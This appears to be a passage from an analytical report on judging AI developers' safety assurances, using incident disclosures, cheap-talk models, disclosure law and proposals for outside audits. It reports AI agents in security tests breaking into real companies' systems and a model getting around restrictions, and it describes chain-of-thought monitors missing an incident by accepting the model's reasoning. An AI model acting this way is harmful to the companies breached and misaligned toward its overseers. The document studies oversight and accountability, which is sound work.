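Google confirmed its three incidents only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). In late July, Irregular, the security firm that ran the test, had told the developers involved. Google "felt the hacks [...] did not require public disclosure", according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Its stated reasons were that the episode was "mistaken identity" and that Gemini had "acted appropriately" because it stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites*).

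These incidents don't seem to contradict any earlier statement by Google. Google (2026) had described monitoring its consumer products after launch, which wouldn't cover another firm's test of a model. On 27 August, about a month after hearing of the incidents, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a new kind of outside testing and wrote that "we don't rely on internal testing alone". That was true, but a reader might have wanted to know what had gone wrong in one such outside test. Google told the affected companies about the incidents but did not tell the public.

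Observers should be careful about counting these incidents as independent failures. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed that breaches at Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all came from the same problem in its tests. (The Hugging Face breach was separate and began on OpenAI's own systems.) Constantin sees this mainly as a problem of managing a supplier. Anthropic's second analysis suggests this is only part of the explanation, since a better-behaved model would have stopped when it found itself on the real internet.

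### Slow to notice or slow to tell?

How long a developer takes to discover an incident mainly reflects its competence, while how long it then takes to disclose the incident mainly reflects its honesty. Anthropic took at least six months to discover the January incident and about three months to discover the earliest of those it reported in July, but it published the July findings six days after identifying them. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach a day after making the connection. Google waited about seven weeks after Irregular told it, and disclosed only when a newspaper was about to publish or already had. In these cases, Anthropic's main weakness was detection and Google's was disclosure. OpenAI's record is harder to classify, because some of its staff noticed warning signs in May but the people who needed to know either did not hear about them or did not understand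 them.

Most of the incidents also fell outside the companies' assurances. A system card mainly describes a model as the public will use it, with its safeguards on. Gioino reports that Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that published tests "maybe have not been representative" of where developers had actually used their models. An assurance about a released product can therefore be true while the same model, without its safeguards, does harm inside the company or at a contractor. Observers should check which version of a system an assurance covers and where it applies.

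### Assurances that outsiders supported

Some assurances have held up under outside review. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, and Mowshowitz accepted its November judgement on biological weapons. Both disputed Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up its research. In 2025 Stein-Perlman found that DeepMind's models scored low enough on hacking tests to suggest they were not dangerous, as the company said, although it hadn't explained its thresholds.

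Agreement like this is stronger evidence than a company's word, especially when it comes from critics willing to disagree on other points. But an outsider who works from the developer's data can repeat the developer's mistakes. Before August, anyone who relied on Anthropic's list of known incidents would have missed the one from January.

### Why "low risk" is hard to refute

A company can correctly call a risk low and still have an accident. The three incidents that Anthropic found in July involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Most people would call that rate low, but intruders still got into several organisations' systems. "Low" means little unless the company says whether it is describing the risk per run, per model or per year.

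*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring had caught the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Across 100 million responses, that could still mean almost 10,000 cases.

An accident should nevertheless change an observer's mind. Suppose that a careful developer has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 20% chance. An observer who is 80% confident that a company is careful should drop to 29% after one accident:

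$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.02}{0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.29$$

A year without an accident would have raised that confidence only to 83%. After the accident, the observer would need twelve accident-free years in a row to return to 80%.

Quiet years are even weaker evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of a disaster in each trial is $p$, and trials are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ trials without one is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest value of $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

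$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, after $n$ trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For example, if developers had released 50 powerful models without a catastrophe, the risk per model could still be as high as about 6%. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, they would need to release 3,000 models without a catastrophe.

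People use a company's models millions of times a day, but those uses count as safety trials only for failures that ordinary use could trigger. Anthropic said it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its permitted limits. Ordinary uses of Claude, such as writing emails, provided no trials of that situation. New models also differ from old ones, so even a long record without failures may come from systems that nobody uses any more.

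The rule also assumes that somebody sees every failure. If observers detect only a fraction $d$ of them, the limit rises to

$$p \approx \frac{3}{dn}$$

Anthropic's first search found three of the four serious incidents now known. If its searches always caught three-quarters of failures, then finding none in n trials would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 4/n, instead of the 3/n given by the rule of three. The real fraction caught could be lower, since there may be incidents that no search has found.

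Misbehaviour may also be getting harder to detect. Developers often check for it by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing". When Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on its past incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review agents' records "super, super unreliable". If monitors can make the same mistake as the model, the absence of known harm is weak evidence of safety.

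### What is an incident report worth?

An incident report is evidence of problems with a company's systems, but it is often also evidence that the company is candid. Observers can weigh the two using the formula for the strength of an assurance, $1/(1-cs)$, where, as before, $c$ is the probability that the developer is candid and $s$ is the probability that its tests would catch a dangerous system.

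Suppose an observer starts with $c = 0.7$ and $s = 0.8$, and lowers $s$ to 0.6 after any serious incident because the company's checks failed to prevent it. Suppose also that a candid company would disclose such an incident unprompted 75% of the time and an uncandid one 15% of the time. The last column shows how far the company's next assurance should move someone undecided about whether a system is safe.

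| What the observer has learned | Candour ($c$) | Safety skill ($s$) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the next assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 0.70 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 69% |
| An incident that the company disclosed unprompted | 0.92 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 69% |
| An incident that the press revealed first | 0.41 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 57% |

With these numbers, when a company discloses an incident unprompted, the trust it gains by disclosing almost exactly offsets the trust it loses because of the incident. If the press reveals the incident instead, the company's next assurance is considerably weaker. The numbers are guesses, and different ones would give a different balance. For example, if the incident showed that the company's tests were nearly useless, no amount of candour would make its assurances credible.

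None of the real cases fits a row exactly. Anthropic's July report is closest to an unprompted disclosure, since the victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. But secrecy would have been risky, because OpenAI had gone public nine days earlier, and Irregular and at least two victims knew by then. Hugging Face was already investigating, so OpenAI had less choice and its prompt admission is weaker evidence of candour. Google's case belongs nearer the bottom row, though a candid company might sincerely have thought that a model stopping by itself was not worth announcing.

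Observers should treat corrections similarly. Anthropic's September report showed that its July explanation had been wrong and made the company's models look worse, so a company that wasn't candid would have had little reason to publish it. Anthropic had also said in July that it would update its account if details changed. After the next incident, observers should give less weight to Anthropic's first explanation than to the one that follows a full investigation.

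Comparing companies by their incident counts would make those that search hardest look worse. Anthropic found its fourth case because it went back to its records, and a developer that never searches its logs will have nothing to report. Observers should therefore ask how many test runs each company has searched, and who checked the search, before drawing conclusions from its count.

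## How much should a developer's financial and political interests count?

The calculations so far have used a single level of candour for each developer, whatever the subject. But a company may be honest about most things and still shade the truth when a lot of money depends on it. In autumn 2026, for example, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while it warned the public about AI and vouched for its own models. Since the early 1980s, economists have used models to work out when a speaker with a stake in the outcome still deserves some belief.

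### Why interested speakers are vague

Most safety claims are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making them, whether they are true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a speaker who knows something that a listener doesn't. The listener acts on the speaker's message, and the action affects them both. If their interests differ, the speaker divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range contains the truth. The closer their interests, the more the speaker can convey.

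An example adapted from Dean's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2017) shows why. Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its system is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a regulator knows only that every level is equally likely. The regulator chooses how strict the precautions are. If the danger is $m$, the developer wants precautions of $m$ and the regulator wants slightly more, $m + a$. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would understate the danger by $a$, so the regulator can't believe them.

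A rating of "low" or "high" can still be credible. Let $t$ be the level of danger where "low" ends. On hearing "low", the regulator assumes the average danger in that range and sets precautions at $t/2 + a$. On hearing "high", the regulator sets them at $(1+t)/2 + a$. The developer has no reason to misreport if, when the danger is exactly $t$, it dislikes the two responses equally:

$$t - \left(\frac{t}{2} + a\right) = \left(\frac{1+t}{2} + a\right) - t \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{1}{2} + 2a$$

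With $a = 0.1$, "low" covers everything up to 0.7. The same reasoning gives the largest number of ratings that can be credible for each gap between the two sides' interests:

| Gap in interests ($a$) | Most ratings possible | Danger levels that the lowest rating covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0 to 0.90 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1, so the rating says nothing |

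The developer in this example never lies, but the more its interests differ from the regulator's, the more danger "low" can include. Companies may have other reasons for using words like "low" and "very low", such as real uncertainty, but a reader should assume that such words cover more danger than they would from a neutral speaker.

The model assumes that both sides know how far apart their interests are, that they talk only once, and that the listener reasons perfectly. It also always allows an outcome called "babbling", in which the listener ignores every message, so the speaker has no reason to say anything informative. Observers who dismiss everything a developer says could help bring this about.

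Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, describes Wang, Spezio and Camerer's laboratory test of the theory. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver did best by matching the true number. Depending on the version, the sender did best if the receiver matched it or chose a number one or two higher. As the theory predicts, messages conveyed less as the players' interests moved apart. But they still conveyed something when the gap was two, where the theory predicts they should convey nothing. Senders exaggerated less than the theory predicts, and receivers trusted the messages more than they should have.

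The researchers modelled their experiment on Henry Blodget, a stock analyst at Merrill Lynch who rated companies from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell). From 1999 to 2001 he gave no internet company a 4 or a 5. He recommended shares in one of them while Merrill Lynch was seeking its business. After the price collapsed, he kept his public rating unchanged but disparaged the company in private emails. He was eventually banned from the industry for life and fined millions of dollars. Even without the emails, investors could have noticed that he never gave internet companies the two lowest ratings.

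Subtracting the expected exaggeration only partly solves the problem. If an analyst adds one point to every rating, a listener who knows this can subtract it. But an analyst who expects the subtraction will add two. Crawford finds that most people in these experiments reason only one to three steps ahead, which is why some exaggeration succeeds.

### Telling the truth until it matters

A developer makes many statements over the years, so it has a reputation to protect. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a speaker whose motives the listener doesn't know. A friendly speaker always tells the truth, and a hostile one does the same to build credibility, until a lie is important enough to be worth losing that credibility.

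Suppose a company's credibility is worth $500 million to it over the coming years. An opportunistic company would admit to a flaw that costs $20 million in sales and hide one that would cost $2 billion. An observer who starts 70% confident that the company is honest, and then sees ten accurate reports about small flaws, should still be 70% confident, because an opportunist would have made the same reports. If an opportunist would have lied about a fifth of the small flaws, the ten reports would raise confidence to 96%.

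An accurate report therefore counts in a company's favour only to the extent that a dishonest company would have been tempted to lie. So the earlier assumption that evidence of candour carries over from one subject to another may not hold when the stakes are higher on the second subject. A good reputation is also least reassuring when a company's whole future depends on one launch or share sale, because the company then has little to lose from being caught afterwards.

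In Sobel's model, one false statement exposes a dishonest speaker. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to speakers whose own information is imperfect. Because honest speakers in this version are sometimes wrong, a dishonest one can pass off a lie as a mistake. The paper shows that insiders in financial markets can mislead the public repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

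For example, suppose honest companies are right 80% of the time. A dishonest company with equally good evidence deliberately reverses a quarter of its reports, so it is right 65% of the time ($0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2$). One false report lowers an observer's confidence that the company is honest from 70% to only 57%:

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.35} \approx 0.57$$

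It would take about 60 reports with known outcomes, on average, for a dishonest developer's record to lower that confidence to 5%. Developers make only a few important assurances a year, and observers may never learn whether most of them were true. Safety testing is also so imperfect that a developer can nearly always plausibly claim its tests missed the problem. Fear for its reputation will therefore restrain a dishonest developer much less than it would if outsiders could quickly settle every claim.

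### When silence is bad news

In the models above, a speaker can lie freely. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check or the law forbids it. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes allowing free lying and ruling out lies as the two main approaches to strategic communication. Both apply to developers' statements, since a system card contains test results that someone could in principle check and judgements that nobody can.

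Suppose each developer's system has scored between 1 and 5 on a safety test, with 5 the safest and all scores equally likely. If readers treat a missing score as an average one, a 3, then developers with a 4 or a 5 will publish. Readers will then realise that missing scores are 3 or lower and average 2, so developers with a 3 will publish too. Those with a 2 will follow, and only the worst developers will have any reason to stay silent. In equilibrium, readers assume the worst about any missing score, and developers disclose everything.

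This works only if publishing costs nothing and readers know that the developer has a score. When Google kept quiet about its agents' intrusions, outsiders couldn't draw any conclusion from the silence because they didn't know there was anything to disclose. Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Suppose an unpublished result is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a developer always hides bad results and must keep a share $w$ of the good ones confidential. The probability that a missing result is good is then

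$$\frac{w}{1 + w}$$

Suppose half of a developer's results are good, and it publishes all the good ones except those it must keep confidential, and none of the bad ones. If nothing needs to be confidential, the chance that an unpublished result is good is zero. If half of the good results must be confidential, the chance is 33%. If 90% must be, it is 47%, close to the original 50%, so observers learn almost nothing from the silence. A developer that wants its silences to look innocent can help by stating in advance what it will publish.

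Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A reader of a system card that highlights four of twenty safety tests should likewise assume that the other sixteen went no better than the worst of those four.

The same reasoning applies to wording. Milgrom notes that if a salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer might infer that it doesn't exceed it by much. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. A reader who asked why it had chosen that number would have guessed that the true figure was just below two, which is what the private version of the report estimated.

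Both kinds of model are relevant to a sale of shares. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) begins with a company seeking money from investors by showing them an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of its technology. Each item may be accurate, but the company chose which ones to show.

### Statements against interest

Courts and historians give extra weight to statements that harm the speaker's own interests. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models when this is right. In the model, an adviser is either honest and wants what the listener wants, or biased and always recommends the same thing.

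Suppose an observer is undecided about whether a system is safe and 70% confident that the developer is honest. An honest developer reports what its evidence indicates, which is right 80% of the time, while a biased one always says "safe". The two possible reports then have very different effects:

- If the developer says "dangerous", it must be honest. The observer's belief that the system is safe falls from 50% to 20%, a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of danger.
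- If the developer says "safe", it may be honest or biased. The observer's belief rises only to 66%, a likelihood ratio of about 2, and confidence in the developer's honesty falls to 54%.

The warning is twice as strong as the reassurance only because the observer knows which claim a biased developer would make. If a biased developer would always say "dangerous", perhaps to make its technology look powerful, the reassurance would be twice as strong as the warning. An observer therefore needs to work out what a company wants people to believe before giving it credit for speaking against its interests.

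Morris also found that honest advisers may make a statement that goes against their suspected bias even when the evidence points the other way, because it improves their reputation and so makes people listen to their later advice. If honest developers whose evidence was favourable still said "dangerous" 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a warning in the example would fall from 4 to about 2. If honest advisers care enough about their reputations, their messages convey no information. A company that wants regulators to see it as the responsible one has this motive, even if its intentions are good.

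### What companies do when they can get away with it

Rogers and Stocken tested some of these ideas on company earnings forecasts, in a study that Knowledge at Wharton reports covered 600 companies from 1996 to 2000. They identified managers who had a reason to mislead and checked whether those managers' forecasts differed from the earnings their companies later reported. They also estimated how hard it would have been for investors to notice bias, which depends on how difficult a company's earnings are to predict.

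Managers of companies in financial trouble had a reason to be optimistic, since good news might persuade shareholders to keep them. Managers in industries with few competitors had a reason to be pessimistic, since gloomy forecasts might discourage new rivals. Both biases appeared when investors would have struggled to detect them. Apparently, both the risk of exposure and their own principles restrained the managers.

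Investors responded less to good-news forecasts when the manager had a reason to exaggerate, and this adjustment was about right, since share prices didn't drift afterwards. But they took bad-news forecasts at face value, although these were also predictably biased, and corrected the price only later. Stocken suggested that people may assume a manager who admits bad news must be telling the truth.

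Managers distorted their earnings forecasts even though an audited report would follow within months. Rogers and Stocken cite earlier theoretical work by Stocken showing that managers will nearly always tell the truth if they are patient, investors judge them over a long period, and the later earnings report is informative enough. An AI developer's safety assurance has no equivalent of the earnings report, so observers should expect more bias in it than Rogers and Stocken found in earnings forecasts.

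The study also gives a reason to examine warnings as closely as reassurances. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, so they resemble the firms that talked down their prospects to deter competitors. The resemblance is imperfect, because a forecast of low profits discourages rivals, whereas a warning that AI is extremely powerful might attract them. To deter competitors, such a warning would mainly have to encourage governments to restrict who can build AI.

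### Are warnings about AI a form of marketing?

Many critics believe that AI companies' warnings serve the companies' own interests. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises the power of a product. He complains that company staff give round numbers, such as a 10% chance of human extinction, without evidence, and that journalists repeat them. He writes that he can't tell whether a new warning is real or the company is about to sell shares. He also suspects that companies want regulation because it would raise their rivals' costs.

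Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies to three versions of this theory: that warnings sell products, that they distract from present harms such as plagiarism, and that they lead to rules that favour big companies. He calls all three "clearly false" and makes three arguments.

Experts outside the big AI companies are just as worried as those inside them. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Two of the three scientists known as the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have turned to warning the public. The third, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, isn't worried.

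The second argument is that the leaders expressed the same fears before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 interview, while employed at OpenAI, he said he mainly worked on safety and hoped AI organisations could cooperate on it.

The third argument is that corporate plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". That is a reason to doubt that a company planned one, but companies sometimes adopt bad strategies.

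Likelihood ratios help show how much the first two arguments prove. Suppose an observer thinks a leader is as likely to believe the warnings as to make them only for gain. The percentages below are guesses about how likely each piece of evidence would be in the two cases.

| Evidence | If the leader is sincere | If the leader speaks only for gain | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated experts are as worried | 80% | 60% | 1.3 |
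| The leader voiced the fear years before having a company | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| The warnings get louder as a share sale approaches | 50% | 70% | 0.7 |

The three ratios multiply to about 7.6, which raises the probability that the leader is sincere from 50% to 88%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the second row. For a leader who had not voiced the fear early, the second ratio would be 60% divided by 95%, or about 0.6, and the probability of sincerity would be 38%. Alexander's evidence about Amodei therefore doesn't show that every executive who gives similar warnings is sincere.

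The experts' opinions are weak evidence about the companies' motives, because academics would probably hold the same views about AI whatever those motives were. Some may even have picked up their worry from the companies. The timing of the share sale, which critics emphasise, is also weak evidence. The warnings grew louder in the same months that AI systems became much more capable, so a sincere leader would also have had reason to speak up.

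### Sincere does not mean informative

One of Alexander's first two arguments is better suited to judging whether a leader believes a warning, and the other to judging whether the warning is true. The experts' opinions are little evidence of executives' motives, but they bear directly on the danger. An observer who gave the companies' own warnings no weight would still have to explain why so many independent researchers agree with them. This agreement isn't proof that the warnings are true, because those researchers read much of the same work, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found no link between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risk.

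Amodei's early statements are good evidence that he is sincere, but they also make his present warnings less informative about what Anthropic has discovered. Someone who was already worried in 2013 might have a 95% chance of issuing a general warning today if the company's evidence were alarming and an 80% chance if it weren't, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. An observer learns more when a company changes its assessment, as when Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

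The same distinction applies to people who leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". Few people would give up that much money just to repeat a marketing message. Jones objects that Coxon offered little detail and no evidence about how AI would wipe out humanity. Both points can be right, because a personal sacrifice is much better evidence of how strongly someone holds a belief than of whether the belief is correct.

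### When does a warning cost the company something?

Executives seldom give up shares when they issue a warning, so an observer has to ask what the company would lose if people believed the warning and acted on it. A general warning that AI may one day be catastrophic does the company little harm. It may worry some customers, but it also suggests that the technology is powerful and that whoever leads the field will be very important.

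A specific warning about a product already on sale is harder to attribute to financial interest. When Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests, it gave customers a reason to hesitate and regulators a reason to ask questions, which seems unlikely to help sell the model to businesses. The disclosure may have improved Anthropic's reputation for openness, but if that were the only aim, the company could have picked a less damaging example.

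Announcing bad news can also protect a company. Rogers and Stocken cite research suggesting that managers disclose disappointing earnings early to make lawsuits less likely. Listing dangers in investor documents may serve a similar purpose, since it is harder to sue a company for hiding a risk it described. These warnings are therefore less against a company's interests than they appear.

How much weight a developer's call for regulation deserves as evidence of danger depends on whom the rules would burden. If every developer had to spend $50 million a year on safety tests, that would be 0.5% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 25% for one that earns $200 million, so the larger company might benefit overall. A rule that applied only to the most advanced systems, or that forced the leading companies to slow down, would burden those companies the most. A critic who suspects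 a company of trying to shut out rivals should look at which kind of rule it supports. A rule that helps a company may still be a good one, but the company's support for it is weak evidence that the danger is real.

### Warnings and reassurances from the same company

A company gains most if the public believes that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful and that the company's current products are safe. Observers should be wary when a company says that all the dangers lie in future systems or its competitors' systems, and none in its own current products. Anthropic doesn't fit this description completely, because it has published damaging findings about models already in use.

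The company's two statements about automated research may each have served its interests. In September it said that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, which spared it the extra duties that crossing would bring. In November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" part of the threshold, which might have made its shares more attractive. The statements could both still be true, since progress was fast and two months had passed.

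If the two statements seem to conflict, the one to investors probably deserves more trust. Rogers and Stocken excluded companies that were raising money from their hypotheses because an earlier study had found that such companies made unbiased forecasts when the threat of lawsuits was severe. A misleading system card carries no such threat from shareholders unless investors rely on it. The wording matters too, because "may" protects Anthropic if the threshold turns out to be further away.

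An observer can use Morris's figures for most other pairs of statements. A reassurance about a product the company wants to sell deserves a likelihood ratio nearer 2 than 4, and an admission about the same product that goes against the company's interests deserves a ratio of 4. A general warning belongs somewhere in between, because the company has an interest both in giving it and in withholding it.

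### The critics have interests too

Jones's article appears on the website of Pull The Plug, a campaign that benefits when readers distrust AI companies and that uses the same page to ask for donations and recruit people for a march. LeCun's company might suffer if governments took the danger more seriously, while researchers who study AI safety may gain funding and influence. Some former employees have founded organisations to warn about AI, and their reputations now depend on that warning. An observer who discounts Amodei's claims because of his position should discount the claims of all these people too, although they usually have far less money at stake.

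A critic who would call any warning hype is no more informative than a developer who would call any system safe. Jones accepts that rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, so he isn't that kind of critic. He objects mainly to the exaggeration. But he goes too far when he writes that there is no evidence of AI improving itself. Anthropic had reported two months earlier that AI was significantly speeding up the company's research, which is some evidence, even though Anthropic has an interest in saying so.

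A speaker's interests matter most when listeners have only the speaker's word to rely on. Alexander's strongest evidence is a dated record of a 2013 conversation, which readers can look up regardless of what they think of him or Anthropic. Readers can also check Jones's complaint that companies keep their training data secret, because anyone can see whether a company has published its data.

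## What makes a safety claim easier to believe?

A safety claim is easier to believe when others can check it. The prospect of a check may discourage a developer from making a false claim, and the check itself may expose one. True claims survive checks more often than false ones do, so observers should assign a higher likelihood ratio to a claim that has survived a check.

An unchecked assurance has a likelihood ratio of $1/(1-cs)$, where $c$ stands for the developer's candour and $s$ for its skill at safety testing, as before. Suppose an outside check would expose a false assurance with probability $k$, independently of the developer's own tests, and would never reject a true one. An assurance that survives the check then has a likelihood ratio of

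$$\frac{1}{(1-cs)(1-k)}$$

With $c = 0.7$ and $s = 0.8$, an unchecked assurance raises an undecided observer's belief from 50% to 69%. If a check would catch half of all false assurances, an assurance that passes it raises belief to 82%. If fear of the check also makes the developer more candid, so that $c$ rises to 0.9, belief reaches 88%. Preparing for a check can help too, as when Anthropic found a January incident it had missed while collecting records for METR.

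### From interviews to legal filings

Greenblatt used similar reasoning when he assessed Amodei's coding forecast for Redwood Research. He wouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements, even about simple facts, unless something more official and precise backed them up. But he believed specific, non-speculative claims in Anthropic's system cards "because there are more mechanisms that prevent falsehoods". He didn't list the mechanisms, but they presumably include review by the people who ran the tests. The table applies his reasoning to other channels and ranks them from weakest to strongest. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has counted errors by channel.

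| Channel | What could stop a false statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interview or social media post | The speaker's own care | Amodei calling his coding forecast "absolutely true" |
| Company announcement | Colleagues who edit it | OpenAI's July account of the Hugging Face breach |
| System card or risk report | Staff who ran the tests, and critics who study the document | Anthropic's assurance about Mythos 5.1 |
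| Report that outsiders have checked against private evidence | The outside reviewers | Anthropic's August risk report, after METR's review |
| Registration document for a sale of shares | Lawyers, and investors who can sue | Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold |

An outside review is more likely to detect a false statement, but a registration document exposes the company to heavier punishment for one, so the last two could go in either order.

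Beliefs that a company merely allows people to hold rank below all of these. Greenblatt thinks Anthropic's leaders leave some convenient misconceptions uncorrected, even though some of the leaders know better. His main examples are the beliefs that Anthropic won't push the frontier of AI and that its scaling policy will keep it from imposing large risks. He thinks these beliefs are most common among Anthropic's own employees.

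The ranking works only for statements that are equally specific. An observer may learn more from a precise figure in an interview than from the word "low" in a system card. A precise statement in an official document can also mislead. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two, but METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

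### Penalties for false statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

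The act exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. That would probably protect an honest mistake like Anthropic's first explanation of its July incidents. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which applies to large developers and can't exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. Even if discovery were certain, the fine alone would not deter a lie that brought in $20 million in sales.

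In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compare SB 53 with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. They argue that SB 53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of verifying them, including safety determinations by third parties. They also say California dropped civil penalties, which is misleading because SB 53 includes its own. But they are right about verification, since the act doesn't require an outside audit.

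Misleading investors can cost a company far more than violating SB 53. Under US securities law, people who buy newly issued shares can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration document without proving that the company knew it was false. If a company sold $20 billion of shares and the price fell 10% when the truth came out, the buyers could claim up to about $2 billion. A 10% chance of paying that would be an expected cost of $200 million, which is 200 times the largest SB 53 penalty for a single violation.

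Investors can sometimes sue a company over an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled that an opinion in a registration statement can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. A company that calls a risk "low" in such a document therefore has more reason to mention contrary evidence than it would in an interview.

But securities law protects shareholders from financial losses, and a danger mainly to other people might barely affect the share price. Listing dangers also helps protect a company from lawsuits, so legal liability adds more credibility to a reassurance in a registration document than to a warning.

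### Four levels of audit

A penalty deters a lie only if somebody might discover it. Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits by outside experts with access to confidential material. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system.
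- **Level 2** is their near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole.
- **Level 3** would require auditors to take still less for granted. The necessary technology and organisations don't exist yet.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

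In terms of the formula, a low-level audit mainly tests the developer's skill and leaves much of its candour unchecked. If an auditor reports no problems at level 1, the company may therefore still have hidden something.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because a model can do harm without reaching the public, and because risk also depends on security and on who makes decisions. Auditors would interview staff, read governance records and choose their own criteria instead of accepting the company's. Their findings would expire when key assumptions stopped being true, since changes to a system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. For example, METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report covered the models as of 15 July, but METR published it on 5 November, two months after Mythos 5.1 came out.

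The proposal would also protect auditors' independence through measures such as disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. Its many authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, nonprofit or private evaluators that could gain work from it. Developers accept at least part of the argument. OpenAI wrote in an earlier post about external testing that outside assessors provide "additional protections against self-confirmation".

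### METR's access to Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both arranged for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) says it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

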